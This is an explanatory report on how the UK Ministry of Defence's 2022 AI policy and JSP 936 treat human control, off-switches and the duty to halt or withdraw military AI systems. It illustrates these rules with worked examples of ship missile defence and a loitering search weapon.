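# Deactivation and human control in UK Ministry of Defence AI policy and JSP 936

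## What are the 2022 policy and JSP 936, and what can "stopping" a military AI system mean?

The Ministry of Defence (MOD), the British government department that runs the armed forces, sets its public rules for artificial intelligence (AI) in two documents. The first is a policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), called "the 2022 policy" here. The second is a set of binding internal rules, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), published as Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936 Part 1 and called "the directive" here. Both apply to weapons and to office software, and neither contains the word "deactivate". Whether they still oblige the armed forces to keep a way of stopping an AI system depends on how binding each document is and on what "stopping" means.

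### The two documents

The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) released its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, under Boris Johnson's government to accompany its Defence AI Strategy. The publication page lists it as a policy paper and gives the date as 15 June 2022. A policy paper commits a department politically, but it is not an Act of Parliament, and the MOD states in the policy that its ethical principles do not change existing legal obligations. The principles apply "from battlespace to back office", across a system's whole life cycle from first concept to disposal, and to any platform or process that includes AI.

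The 2022 policy generally encourages MOD teams to explore ambitious ideas and solve safety problems along the way. It compares AI with electricity. Nobody planning a major system starts by asking whether using electric power is irresponsible, because engineers deal with safety in design, manufacture and use. The MOD accepts that some concepts may prove impossible to deliver safely, but it relies on its processes to produce safe outcomes, not on prohibitions set at the start. The policy is therefore unlikely to contain a flat rule about off-switches.

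The ethical core of the policy is a set of five principles. The MOD wrote them with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body that advised on the use of data and AI, after some 18 months of work and consultation with more than 100 experts. In brief:

- Human-centricity: the MOD must assess the good and bad effects of an AI-enabled system on people, throughout its life.
- Responsibility: identifiable people must answer for the system's outcomes, with clearly defined means of human control.
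- Understanding: the people who work with a system must understand it and its outputs well enough for their role.
- Bias and harm mitigation: those responsible must act in advance to reduce unintended bias and harm.
- Reliability: a system must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

None of the five principles is named for the power to stop a system. Responsibility comes closest because it refers to human control, though control is a broader idea than stopping. CDEI's own account of the work, *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), published the same day, gives a slightly longer version of the reliability principle, under which systems must also be "safe" and be regularly monitored, audited and evaluated. The MOD's headline wording has neither requirement, although its explanatory text calls for regular review and testing of performance limits.

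The MOD published the directive two and a half years later, on 13 November 2024. The accompanying page, the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936* (2024), describes it as the principal policy framework for the safe and responsible adoption of AI in the department. All MOD staff must apply it, from researchers working on an untried concept to the people who scrap the equipment. It applies less directly to suppliers, whom MOD teams must require to demonstrate that they are competent to deliver.

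The directive's examples of software within its scope include programs that recognise objects in surveillance imagery, learning algorithms in autonomous systems, tools that propose courses of action to commanders, and large language models in human resources applications. Its examples of software outside its scope include public search engines, predictive text on phones and, where the risk from their output is low, common office assistants.

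The directive puts the 2022 policy into effect by repeating the five principles word for word and turning them into duties for particular people. Under the responsibility principle, for instance, a project must set out where human involvement takes place and who is accountable in every agreed context of use. Each major MOD organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who sees that its AI is properly assured. Each use of AI must receive an ethical risk rating, which determines how senior the approver must be, up to the department's second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, ministers. The MOD does not list acceptable and unacceptable systems, or the controls that a given type of system, such as an armed drone, needs. It holds that compliance depends on how a system does its job, not on what the job is.

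In the directive, "must" marks a requirement, while "should" marks recommended good practice, which staff are to consider and apply as far as the context allows. For example, staff "must" label any in-scope digital system that contains AI as AI-based. Where such a system gives "advice" to an operator, staff "should" identify other sources of information for judging that advice. A team that skipped the second step would depart from good practice but would not necessarily break a rule.

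Part 1 of JSP 936 is the directive, which staff must follow, and Part 2 is guidance on how to comply. Part 2 is not open to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for project teams working with the MOD. The Defence AI Centre has also published a practitioner's handbook to support the directive, but Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a 2026 law firm commentary, reports that the handbook's section on law, ethics and governance was still in development.

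Even the directive's "must" requirements allow some flexibility. The MOD's cover note calls the document an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished, and tells organisations that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will. For older AI already in service, alignment is a "should". Staff may also tailor the rules where the nature of an AI application makes a requirement impossible to meet, provided they assess and manage the additional risk. The directive is therefore binding but has a recognised way of departing from it, which makes it much firmer than a statement of values but much looser than a technical standard that every system must pass before it enters service.

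Both documents may soon change. The MOD undertook to review the directive at least every two years, so a review is due by November 2026. In June 2026 the defence secretary and the department's most senior officers and officials promised staff a new strategic approach to AI in an open letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2026). Their list of actions includes developing the MOD's "legal and ethical framework for the use of AI", but they don't say what would change. For now ministers still use the 2022 policy's language. Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, told Parliament that Britain would use autonomous weapons with "context-appropriate human involvement", as reported in UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*. This is the MOD's standard for human control, and the form and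 timing of the involvement vary with the system and its use.

### Four senses of stopping

People talk about stopping an attack, a machine or a whole programme. Stopping an AI system has four senses worth distinguishing, and the MOD defines none of them in the 2022 policy or JSP 936.

"Stopping" a military AI system can mean aborting, which is calling off a single attack or a weapon already in flight. For example, an armed drone might patrol a valley with orders to find and destroy rocket launchers. It classifies a lorry as a launcher and releases a missile. Seconds later, the operator sees civilians beside the lorry and steers the missile into an empty field. The drone continues its patrol and may attack something else a minute later.

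Suppose instead that the operator notices the drone following a convoy of ambulances. The drone has not fired a missile, but it is preparing to attack. The operator orders it to stop following the convoy and circle over a safe area. The operator has made the drone disengage, which means break off its current task or engagement. The drone is still flying and its software is still running.

Deactivation means switching off a deployed system or its autonomous mode. For the drone, this would probably mean taking manual control, or bringing it home and powering it down. An aircraft that lost all power in flight could crash on people below, so "off" has to mean a condition that engineers have planned for. A system can "fail safe", by falling back to a harmless state, or "fail operational", by continuing to work despite a fault. Paragraph 209 of the directive mentions both as options to consider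 carefully where the AI may operate outside the conditions its designers had in mind.

Lastly, suppose that within one month three drones of the same model mistake farm machinery for launchers, and headquarters grounds every drone of that model until specialists have reviewed the software. This is withdrawal from use, an organisational decision about a type of system. It may take days and does not require a button on the drone.

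Having one of these powers does not imply having the others. A force can ground its whole fleet and still be unable to recall a missile it has already launched. An operator may be able to deactivate a drone but not the weapon it has just fired, if the weapon has no radio link. The claim that a system "can be stopped" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which of the four powers is meant.

The same terms are harder to apply when the AI only advises. Decision-support software sorts information and proposes options, and people act on them. The British Army's Asgard programme is a current example. In January 2026 the MOD named 26 companies that will develop software for the "decide" stage of finding and striking targets, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. With such software, aborting means rejecting a proposed target or,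 if a commander has already ordered the strike, calling it off. People call off a strike by radio, and the software may have no part in it. Disengaging means taking the software off one job, such as ranking targets near a hospital, while it continues elsewhere. Deactivating it means closing the tool or disabling its AI functions, after which staff plan by other means. Withdrawing it means removing a version of the software from every headquarters pending review.

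Switching off a program is physically easier than landing a drone, but its effects are harder to undo because its suggestions may already be in a target list or have shaped an officer's understanding of the battle. The MOD acknowledges part of this difficulty in the directive, noting that errors in digital systems may be subtler than those of physical machines because plausible but wrong outputs can mislead people into poor decisions. An off-switch is also of limited use to a headquarters that no longer has the staff or information to plan without the software, so the recommendation about alternative sources matters more than the word "should" suggests.

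The popular phrase "kill switch" is best avoided here. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026), a War on the Rocks commentary on British military AI, uses it to refer to anxieties in Westminster about relying on American technology. The worry is presumably that a foreign power could turn off a British system, which is a separate matter from whether British personnel can turn off their own.

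### Duty, capability and supervision

Rules about stopping a system can impose a duty to stop it or require the capability to do so. Under a duty, someone must act, as when a commander must ground a drone that misbehaves. Capability means that the equipment and the arrangements around it allow the commander's order to take effect. A rule that every armed drone must carry a working recall command, for example, would require a capability. Paragraph 91 of the directive, under which staff must take an operational system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, reads most naturally as a duty.

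A person who has a duty to stop a system but no means of doing so is answerable for something they cannot do. In other cases, a console has a stop button but nobody has the job of watching the screen. An operator's duty to call off an attack within seconds arguably implies a requirement to build in the means, because the operator could not otherwise comply. The argument is much weaker for a duty to withdraw drones from use, because an organisation can comply by leaving them in the hangar.

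An operator can also lose the capability to stop a drone during an operation. The operator needs a working link, an accurate picture of what the drone is doing, and enough time to respond. In Ukraine, AI-guided drones are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct human control, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). In this case, the jamming that makes autonomy attractive to a commander also cuts off a remote command to stop.

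How much a person must do to stop an attack depends on which decisions the system leaves to people. Under the tightest arrangement, often called having a human "in the loop", a human approves each action. A drone that finds a lorry waits, and doesn't attack if the operator does nothing. A looser arrangement is human supervision with a veto, or a human "on the loop". The drone signals its target and attacks unless the operator intervenes, so the power to abort or disengage becomes the main safeguard. If the operator has only two seconds to veto, that safeguard has little practical value. A system can also operate with neither approval nor veto, in which case people exercise whatever control they have beforehand, for example by choosing the area, the time limit and the class of target.

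The 2022 policy allows all of these. The MOD insists on context-appropriate human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but adds that this could mean real-time supervision or "control exercised through the setting of a system’s operational parameters". Its example is the defence of a ship against hypersonic missiles, where the system may have to open fire faster than a human could react. Semafor reported in June 2026 that British officials were considering lifting requirements that humans should always choose targets, but the published policy does not set so strict a rule. According to *Βρετανία* (2026), published by the Greek outlet Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, the armed forces minister, Al Carns, had just told the *Financial Times* that some British missile systems can already find and engage targets with limited human intervention, and that his position did not conflict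 with official policy.

The directive treats autonomy as a continuum from manual operation to full autonomy. Paragraph 32 describes an autonomous system as one that takes high-level goals from human operators, perceives its surroundings and acts to bring about a desired state. It can choose among several courses of action "without depending on human oversight and control, although these may still be present". Its overall activity may be predictable even if its individual actions are not, and it may be able to change its own behaviour through machine learning. An automated system, by contrast, performs only pre-programmed actions.

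Under that description, a system can be autonomous with or without a supervisor, so the label alone does not establish whether a stop command exists. A footnote to paragraph 35 partly addresses this by requiring human involvement throughout the life cycle that achieves "meaningful human control" over the system's operation and effects. But the level of supervision does not determine which ways of stopping a system are available. The crew of the ship in the MOD's example could not veto each shot, but they might well be able to switch the defensive system out of automatic mode before a friendly aircraft came into range.

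## What human control does the 2022 policy require?

The 2022 policy requires human involvement in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. It does not require that anyone watch the weapon while it attacks or be able to stop it. The MOD decides what form human involvement takes for each system, so whether a weapon has a recall command or an off-switch depends on how designers, duty holders and commanders apply a few general clauses.

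### Context-appropriate human involvement

The policy's main rule, on its page about AI-enabled weapons, requires context-appropriate human involvement. Either real-time supervision or preset operational parameters can satisfy this rule, but the UK Ministry of Defence does not define supervision or list the parameters. Supervision presumably means that someone monitors what the weapon is doing and can intervene.

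Because the two forms are alternatives, a weapon that nobody supervises after launch can meet the standard. The MOD warns that insisting on supervision at all times may be an "unnecessary and inappropriate constraint on operational performance". Al Carns, the armed forces minister, took a similar position in 2026. According to Info7's *Evalúa Reino Unido usar armas sin intervención humana*, he told a forum on military drones in Riga that human supervision should be normal but that Britain also needed to be able to remove it in certain circumstances.

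Other statements on the same page favour more human involvement. The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) does not believe that a more autonomous system is necessarily a more capable one. Its default is "human-machine teaming", in which people and software share a task. It expects this to provide much of the speed and accuracy that AI offers without handing over "problematic levels of discretion or judgement". It also undertakes to work out what human involvement is necessary as systematically as it reviews the legality of new weapons. But these statements set no minimum, and the MOD names no situation in which real-time supervision is compulsory.

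The government was already using the phrase in November 2021, when a peer asked in the House of Lords whether it would state unequivocally that no autonomous drone could take a life without human engagement. The minister replied that British forces do not use lethal systems "without context-appropriate human involvement", according to Parallel Parliament (2021), a website that republishes parliamentary records. After the policy came out, the Bishop of Oxford asked when supervision would count as a constraint, and whether British weapons would remain under human supervision at the point of any decision to take a human life. Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about autonomous weapons* (2022) reproduces the written answer from the defence minister, Baroness Goldie. She repeated the two forms of control and added that "safeguards, process and technical controls" could sometimes provide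 rigorous control without real-time supervision. Technical controls might include an off-switch, but she did not mention one, and she did not give the assurance the bishop had asked for.

The 2022 policy does not tie the required supervision to a system's degree of autonomy. There is a reasonable case for this, since the same weapon might need constant supervision over a city and very little over open ocean. The MOD's Defence AI Strategy has a five-step scale of autonomy, reproduced in UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality*. On the fourth step, an operator selects an action and the system carries it out under supervision in specified conditions. On the fifth, the system makes its own decisions within goals that people have defined. The 2022 policy attaches no form of human involvement to either step, so readers cannot tell from a system's place on the scale whether an operator must be able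 to intervene.

Annex C, on lethal autonomous weapon systems, is the part of the policy that comes closest to a prohibition. In it, the UK Ministry of Defence calls weapons that attack without context-appropriate human involvement "not acceptable" and opposes creating or using them. It reasons that such weapons could not satisfy the basic principles of international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, or the ministry's own ethical principles. The annex also says that the United Kingdom has no "fully autonomous" weapons and does not intend to develop any, though this promise is easy to overrate.

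The United Kingdom's *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, submitted in 2024, defines fully autonomous weapons as those that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility and accountability. Under this definition, a weapon that searches for targets unsupervised within preset limits is not fully autonomous as long as the limits count as appropriate involvement and someone is accountable for its use. The promise therefore adds very little to the standard.

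In the same submission, the United Kingdom partly explained what the standard requires. The meaningful human control that the directive also calls for must be enough to satisfy British policy, ethical principles and IHL. Suitably qualified people must exercise judgement to "influence, direct or limit" the system's behaviour. A soldier who pressed a launch button without knowing what the weapon would attack would presumably not meet this requirement. But people can meet it by limiting the weapon's behaviour before launch.

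Richard Moyes, co-founder of the campaign group Article 36, responded on the day of publication in *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"* (2022). He welcomed the recognition that some weapons are unacceptable, but objected that the wording of the standard "could mean almost anything". That slightly overstates the problem, because the MOD does exclude weapons for which no human is responsible, but Moyes was right that the policy offers no test for deciding whether a particular arrangement is appropriate. He had sat on the panel of outside experts that advised the MOD on its five ethical principles, though the MOD says the panel had no part in its policy on lethal autonomous weapons. A House of Lords committee later urged the government to ensure human control at all stages of a system's life, according to Computer Weekly's *Lords split over UK government approach to autonomous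 weapons*.

### The clauses closest to a stop requirement

The policy does not contain the words "deactivate", "disengage", "override" or "stop". Its nearest terms concern other things. "Decommissioning" marks the end of a system's life, and someone must be responsible for the system until then. Personnel may need to understand a system's potential "fail states", the conditions in which it no longer works properly, but knowing that a drone has failed does not mean they can recall it. Those responsible for a system are to set "safeguards and performance thresholds" throughout its life. A threshold could trigger a halt, but the policy does not specify what happens when a system crosses one. JSP 936 partly fills this gap with bounds on behaviour.

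A rule can require a stop command without using any of these words, so three clauses under the responsibility principle deserve a closer look.

One of the UK Ministry of Defence's requirements is "a clear and consistent articulation" of the means, nature and limitations of human control. To comply, a project team must write down who controls the system, how, and where that control ends. A team building a missile that nobody can recall could comply by recording that control ends at launch. Designers don't have to add a stop command under this clause, but they do have to disclose that one is missing, which is useful to whoever has to approve the missile.

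The MOD goes further in the next clause. It accepts that the level of control will vary, but holds that "the ability to exercise human judgement over their outcomes is essential". People can only judge an outcome if they know roughly what the system will do, so a weapon that its operator could only switch on would not comply. The designer would have to give the operator clear information about how the weapon picks its targets and how often it errs, and some way to act on that information, such as settings for area and time.

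Whether the operator must also be able to intervene after launch depends on how predictable the outcome is. If a commander fires a weapon at an isolated bunker 40 seconds away, the decision to fire is a judgement over the outcome, because very little can change in that time. If the weapon instead searches for an hour in a place where people come and go, the commander has judged a situation that may no longer exist when the weapon strikes. In that case the clause supports an argument for a recall command, although the MOD does not make that argument.

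The last of the three clauses concerns the duty holder, the named person who answers for activities that could endanger life. The heads of the MOD's largest budget-holding organisations designate duty holders. The policy says there "must" be no deployment or use without clear lines of responsibility and accountability, and that duty holders "should not" accept these unless satisfied that they can exercise "control commensurate with the various risks". It is therefore stricter about assigning responsibility than about when a duty holder should refuse it. As worded, the duty holder accepts or declines the responsibility rather than the system itself, although a system that nobody will answer for cannot be deployed.

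This is the strongest of the three clauses because it ties the amount of control to the danger. For software that sorts spare-parts orders, being able to close the program would probably be enough. But an officer asked to take responsibility for a new armed drone that may fly for hours near villages could refuse to accept it without a recall command. The design team might add the command, or it might offer a 20-minute limit on each flight or a narrower set of targets, which the officer could accept instead. The clause therefore gives the officer grounds to demand a way of stopping the drone, but it does not require the designer to build one. It also relies heavily on the officer's judgement, since the MOD supplies no measure of when control is commensurate with risk.

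*What does Responsibility mean in the context of AI development*, an online training card made with the MOD's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), explains the same principle to project teams much more explicitly than the policy does. It lists "activation and deactivation protocols" and override capabilities among the ways of defining human control, and it advises that designers must allow operators to intervene or override decisions when necessary. Operators need both the authority and the ability to act quickly. A team that followed this advice would build in most of what the policy leaves out. The card is evidence of how people close to the MOD understand good design, but it is not binding. Its disclaimer describes it as a discussion tool, and using it does not replace the ethical risk assessment or the other processes in the directive.

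### The request for operational guidance

Officers who had to apply the standard needed more guidance than the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" gave them. On 5 September 2022, within three months of the policy's publication, a peer asked what plans the government had to elaborate on the phrase, so that MOD officials and the armed forces would have operational guidance on which weapons, practices and uses were acceptable. In her answer of 20 September, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022), Baroness Goldie wrote that officials and military colleagues were exploring how to put the policy into effect, and that this would include "further elaboration" of the concept.

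She pointed to legal review as a source of guidance on particular weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. In Britain, serving military lawyers carry out the review, and their assessment informs the instructions and authorisations for using the weapon. A lawyer could conclude, for example, that a weapon is lawful only in open country, or only for ten minutes at a time, and the instructions would include that limit. But her answer did not include a general rule about when an operator must be able to intervene.

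A peer later asked whether users must understand a weapon's effects in each specific context for its use to be acceptable. The minister replied, in an answer also on Parallel Parliament, that commanders and operators receive training in the appropriate parameters of use for their domain and operating context. The minister did not commit to requiring that users foresee what a weapon will do in a specific situation, which is harder than knowing its approved limits.

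The directive, *JSP936 Part1*, followed in November 2024, more than two years after the peer's question. Part of the elaboration was still to come. In the foreword, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) told staff that two of its AI units would work with their teams to develop "additional guidance and practical advice". *The Defence Investment Plan* lists "clear policy frameworks" for dependable AI and for the responsible use of AI among the changes that the MOD promised in 2026.

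### A ship under attack from hypersonic missiles

The MOD's only worked example of control without real-time supervision is a ship defending itself against hypersonic weapons. Rough, assumed figures for a hypothetical ship and missile illustrate how much this example justifies.

Suppose a missile flies at five times the speed of sound (Mach 5), or about 1.7 kilometres per second near sea level. The ship's radar detects it about 31 kilometres away, roughly where a missile skimming the waves would come over the horizon for a radar 30 metres above the water. At that speed, the missile would hit the ship a little over 18 seconds later.

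The crew has less than the full 18 seconds to decide. Suppose the defensive system needs 3 seconds to confirm what it has detected, and must destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres away to protect the ship from fragments. The missile reaches that distance after about 15 seconds. If an interceptor takes 5 seconds to get there, it must launch by about the tenth second. This leaves a person about 7 seconds to look at the screen, decide whether the object is hostile and approve the shot. If four missiles arrive together, the person has less than 2 seconds for each.

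On these figures, the MOD exaggerates slightly when it writes of opening fire "faster than a human could react". Someone could press a button in 7 seconds but could not check much first, so requiring approval for each shot would delay the ship's response and add very little judgement. A missile approaching at high altitude would rise above the horizon much earlier, and the crew might have minutes if the radar could detect it at that point. The case for automatic fire therefore depends on the type of attack as well as the missile's speed.

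Preset parameters can also work well here. An airliner cruises at about 0.25 kilometres per second. If the automatic mode can fire only at objects approaching faster than 1 kilometre per second, it will not fire at airliners as long as the radar measures speed correctly. The crew can decide on that limit in harbour, weeks before an attack.

But the same 18 seconds are no reason to leave out an off-switch. A crew expecting an attack might leave the automatic mode on for hours. If the radar began to report missiles that did not exist, the system might fire interceptors over a nearby fishing fleet. The crew would have no realistic chance of aborting an interceptor that flies for only 5 seconds, but it could switch off the automatic mode and prevent every later shot. An off-switch does not slow the response to a real missile, because nobody has to use it then.

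The MOD does not draw this distinction in the policy. It discusses whether a human must supervise in real time, and its example is convincing on that question for a ship with only seconds to respond. A designer who cited the example as a reason to leave out the off-switch would be reading too much into it, though no clause expressly forbids the omission. The duty holder would be best placed to object.

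A crew needs no radio link to switch off automatic fire on its own ship, but future weapons may be on vessels with no crew. In the investment plan, the Ministry of Defence expects a new naval air defence system to enter service from the early 2030s, with missiles and radars on separate uncrewed vessels and a new combat ship connecting and controlling them. To switch off automatic fire on an uncrewed vessel, the crew would have to send it a command, and an enemy could try to block the signal.

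### A weapon searching an area for half an hour

The ship's crew defends a small space for a few seconds at a time. An offensive weapon may have to search a large space for much longer, which makes it harder to rely on settings chosen in advance. For example, a flying weapon might search a square 10 kilometres on each side for up to 30 minutes and attack any rocket launcher it recognises. At launch, a surveillance drone shows no civilians in the square, but at minute 20 a civilian bus drives in. At 40 kilometres per hour, the bus needs 15 minutes to cross, so it will still be inside when the 30 minutes end.

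If preset limits are the only control, nobody can respond to the bus, because the commander chose the area, the time limit and the target type at minute 0. These settings still offer some protection. If the weapon inspects 3 square kilometres a minute, it will cover about 30 of the 100 square kilometres in the last ten minutes, so it has roughly a 30 per cent chance of finding the bus. If it mistakes one bus in 50 for a launcher, the chance that it attacks this bus is about 0.6 per cent. The same calculation applies to every other vehicle that enters, so a busy road would raise the total risk considerably. A time limit of 15 minutes would have removed the danger to this bus, but the search for launchers would have been less thorough.

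In 2022, Moyes considered it vital to control how long and over how wide an area a system operates, and to understand what it will treat as a target, in order to judge its effects. He regretted that the policy mentions none of these. The MOD's phrase "operational parameters" is broad enough to include all three, but it would also cover a weapon with a loose target description and no time limit, if someone judged that appropriate.

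A working recall link can change the outcome. The surveillance crew reports the bus, and the commander takes a minute or two to consider, then orders the weapon to leave the square. Ten minutes is ample for this, whereas the ship's crew had about 7 seconds. But the link is useless without a way to learn that a recall is needed, for example if the surveillance drone has left and nobody knows the bus is there.

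If the enemy jams the link, the commander's order to leave never reaches the weapon, which then does whatever its designer programmed it to do when it loses contact. If it carries on, only the preset limits protect the bus. If it leaves the square after, say, 30 seconds without a signal, jamming ends the attack, which protects the bus but also gives the enemy an easy defence. Armed forces therefore have a reason to prefer a weapon that carries on. *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, a 2026 opinion article by Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists the ability to operate where the signal is lost among the military attractions of autonomy.

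The 2022 policy would permit any of these designs if the MOD judged the human involvement appropriate to the context, but its clauses support some designs better than others. A judgement made before the ship's battle stays sound because almost nothing except a weapon approaches a ship at Mach 5, whereas the bus's arrival makes the judgement before the search out of date. A duty holder who took the words "commensurate with the various risks" seriously could reasonably insist on a recall link, an automatic departure when the link fails, or a much shorter search. IHL may require more than the policy does, because it can oblige an attacker to cancel an attack.

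### Making human involvement practical across the life cycle

In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a 2024 NATO conference paper, Dstl researchers Boardman and McNeish try to turn the idea of human involvement into something engineers can build and test. They draw on four years of work by a NATO research group. They state that the paper is an overview of MOD-sponsored research, does not represent the MOD's views, and should not be assumed to reflect its current or future policy. Project teams do not have to follow it, but its ideas are close to official thinking. Its list of contextual factors, which runs from the purpose of use to the regulatory environment, matches the one in the United Kingdom's 2024 submission to the UN almost word for word.

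On the NATO group's working description, humans have control when they can make informed choices in time to influence a system, either to bring about an effect they want or to prevent one they don't. The power to prevent an unwanted effect plainly covers stopping an attack, though it also covers good planning. The group breaks control down into six dimensions, each a matter of degree:

- Freedom of choice among the available courses of action.
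- Ability to change the system's behaviour, either in real time or by setting bounds in advance.
- Time to decide and act.
- Understanding of the situation.
- Understanding of the system's state and of the reasons for its outputs.
- Ability to predict what the system will do in different circumstances.

These dimensions explain why the bus is in more danger when the link fails. With a working link, the commander has the time and ability to change the weapon's behaviour, and mainly needs to know about the bus. Once the link is jammed, the commander can influence the weapon only through the settings chosen at launch, so the bus's safety depends on how well the commander predicted the next half hour. The ship's crew is also short of time, but its prediction is much more reliable.

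Boardman and McNeish agree with the MOD that real-time supervision is not always feasible. An enemy may cut communications, a close-range defensive system may have to respond too quickly, or there may be more machines than people can watch. One aim of the £100 million AI taskforce in the MOD's investment plan is to field swarms of uncrewed systems, so the last problem is no longer remote for British forces. Where real-time supervision is not feasible, control exercised in advance may be the only option, but the researchers say it is meaningful only if people have planned for the moral, ethical and legal contingencies. A commander who launches the search weapon would have to ask beforehand what it should do if a bus appears.

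They also warn against the opposite mistake, which they call "nominal human control", where an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy a policy and that person has too little time, understanding or power to affect the result. For example, an officer who approves missile shots every 2 seconds could be blamed for a machine they never really controlled.

To prevent this, the NATO group drafted sample system requirements. A system shall provide "sufficient functionality" for a trained person to affect its behaviour, and "sufficient time" for that person to understand the situation, decide and act. It shall also let a person constrain its effects, for example by time, area or permitted action. For periods without supervision, the user must receive enough information to understand the likely future situation. In the bus example, that might mean knowing about the road and when buses use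 it.

The samples leave the figures blank, and each project has to fill them in and devise a test. For the search weapon, a team might write a stop requirement that a trained operator shall be able to make the weapon leave the square within 20 seconds of giving the order, in at least 95 of 100 trials with a working link. But none of the group's samples includes a stop command, and one or more preset constraints would satisfy the sample on limiting effects. Projects can use the method to require and test a recall link, but they decide whether to do so.

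The rest of the work continues throughout the system's life. Designers divide the tasks between people and machine, and Boardman and McNeish want them to treat the loss of appropriate human involvement as a risk in its own right. Testers check whether real users can exercise the intended control in the full range of conditions, which for the search weapon should include jamming. Before a mission, commanders and operators train with the weapon and set its limits. They can also set "disablement or abort criteria", conditions under which the weapon shuts down or aborts without an order, such as finding a type of vehicle it cannot classify. During the mission, they monitor the weapon and intervene where they can. Afterwards, they report any loss of control, and engineers and trainers use the reports to change the weapon or the way people use it.

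This approach improves on the 2022 policy's choice between supervision and preset parameters because a team can combine the two and check each one. It also exposes problems that a stop button would not solve. Operators might be able to recall every drone in a swarm individually and still lose control of the swarm, because the drones affect one another in ways nobody predicted. Conditions may also change during a campaign, for instance if refugees start using a road that was empty when the lawyers and testers approved the weapon. The commander would then have to reassess the human involvement quickly, in the field and with fewer specialists at hand. The researchers describe this as challenging but necessary if people are to keep control.

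## When does JSP 936 require a system to be halted or taken out of use?

Paragraph 91 is the closest JSP 936 comes to an order to stop an AI system. Where a system presents "unacceptable negative ethical risks", staff must halt its development or deployment "in a safe manner" until they can manage those risks well enough. For example, if an operational system behaves outside "the acceptable bounds", staff must take it out of use until someone "at the appropriate level" has reviewed it. Both requirements use the word "must", so they are binding. They create a duty to withdraw a system from use but do not cover how it should be built.

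### What triggers the duty

The MOD treats an ethical risk as unacceptable in three situations:

- Significant negative impacts are imminent.
- Severe harms are actually occurring.
- Catastrophic risks are present.

Staff therefore don't have to wait until someone is hurt. A drone about to fly into a crowd already meets the description. So does a fault that could cause a catastrophe, even if nothing suggests the catastrophe is near.

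Paragraph 91 sets a lower threshold for impacts that are about to happen, which need only be "significant", than for harms already happening, which must be "severe". Read literally, a moderately serious harm would trigger the duty just before it began and stop triggering it afterwards. The MOD is very unlikely to have meant that, and a continuing harm usually has more harm about to follow, so the duty could still apply. Paragraph 91 also does not define "significant", "severe" or "catastrophic", which is a bigger problem. The criteria are probably in the ethical risk assessment toolkit that *Supporting Resources* lists under the restricted Part 2.

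The scope of the example about acceptable bounds is also unclear. Because the sentence begins "For example", a lawyer could argue that it applies only where the behaviour also creates one of the three situations. A drone that strays 50 metres outside its approved area over empty moorland could then stay in service. On a wider reading, any behaviour outside the bounds is enough. This reading has some support in the text, because the MOD writes that behaviour may be out of bounds "including on ethical grounds", which implies other grounds, such as poor performance. The wider reading is also easier to apply, since an officer can compare an error rate with a limit more quickly than judge whether a harm is severe. But it works only if the project has set limits and someone is monitoring the system closely enough to notice when it exceeds them.

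### Speed, safety and military need

The MOD sets no deadline for a halt, but the word "imminent" implies urgency, because a halt must come before the harm to prevent it. The sequence is clearer. The system comes out of use before the review, so staff don't need to wait for one. However, the two sentences set different conditions for restarting. One requires that staff can manage the risks and the other requires only that a review has taken place, so a careful officer would insist on both.

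How to halt a system "in a safe manner" depends on the system and its surroundings. A development team can simply stop its trials. An uncrewed lorry in the middle of a convoy might block the road if it stopped suddenly, so a safe halt could mean letting it drive on to the next lay-by. A ship under missile attack may be better off with a faulty defensive system than with none, at least for the next minute. The phrase sensibly allows a delay in such cases, but a commander could also use it to justify running a bad system for days because no convenient moment has come. Preparation shortens the delay, and the directive calls it essential that training covers situations that trigger "reversionary ways of working", the older methods people fall back on when the AI is unavailable.

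Paragraph 91 contains no exception for military need. But under paragraph 93, ethical risks may require trade-offs with operational effectiveness, and the RAISO must ensure that someone identifies and manages the risks of these trade-offs. The two paragraphs are consistent if commanders weigh military benefit when they decide whether a risk is unacceptable. Once they decide that it is, the halt is compulsory, but they still have considerable room to decide that a useful system's risks are acceptable.

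The paragraph clearly covers one of the four senses of stopping, withdrawal from use. It probably covers deactivation too, since a system that is still running is hard to describe as out of use. A safe halt might require a drone to disengage, but the MOD does not say so, and it does not mention aborting an attack.

### Who could give the order

The MOD wrote the duty in the passive voice, so it does not identify who must give the order. Several people might have the authority to give it. Senior leaders who oversee an AI system must review its ethical risks and keep evidence of their decisions. Risk owners must judge throughout the system's life whether the evidence justifies confidence in it. Each project must state who is ultimately accountable for the system's use. In a well-run project, one of these people would have clear authority to halt the system, but the directive does not require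 the project to record who that is or who may act when that person cannot be reached.

Each RAISO oversees assurance and must set up suitable roles with defined responsibilities. The officials in charge of medium- or high-risk projects must tell the RAISO about those projects. When a system passes from a development organisation to an operational one, the new RAISO must "understand and accept the risk" of using it, and could presumably keep the system out of service by refusing.

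However, a RAISO would not normally be the person who stops a system already in service. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a Ministry of Defence report on the RAISOs' work, describes their role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". They are not responsible for the direct operational deployment of AI. People close to a system manage most of its risks, and project leaders escalate the more serious ones. RAISOs must make sure that a route for escalation exists, so a RAISO would be at fault if nobody knew where to report a dangerous drone.

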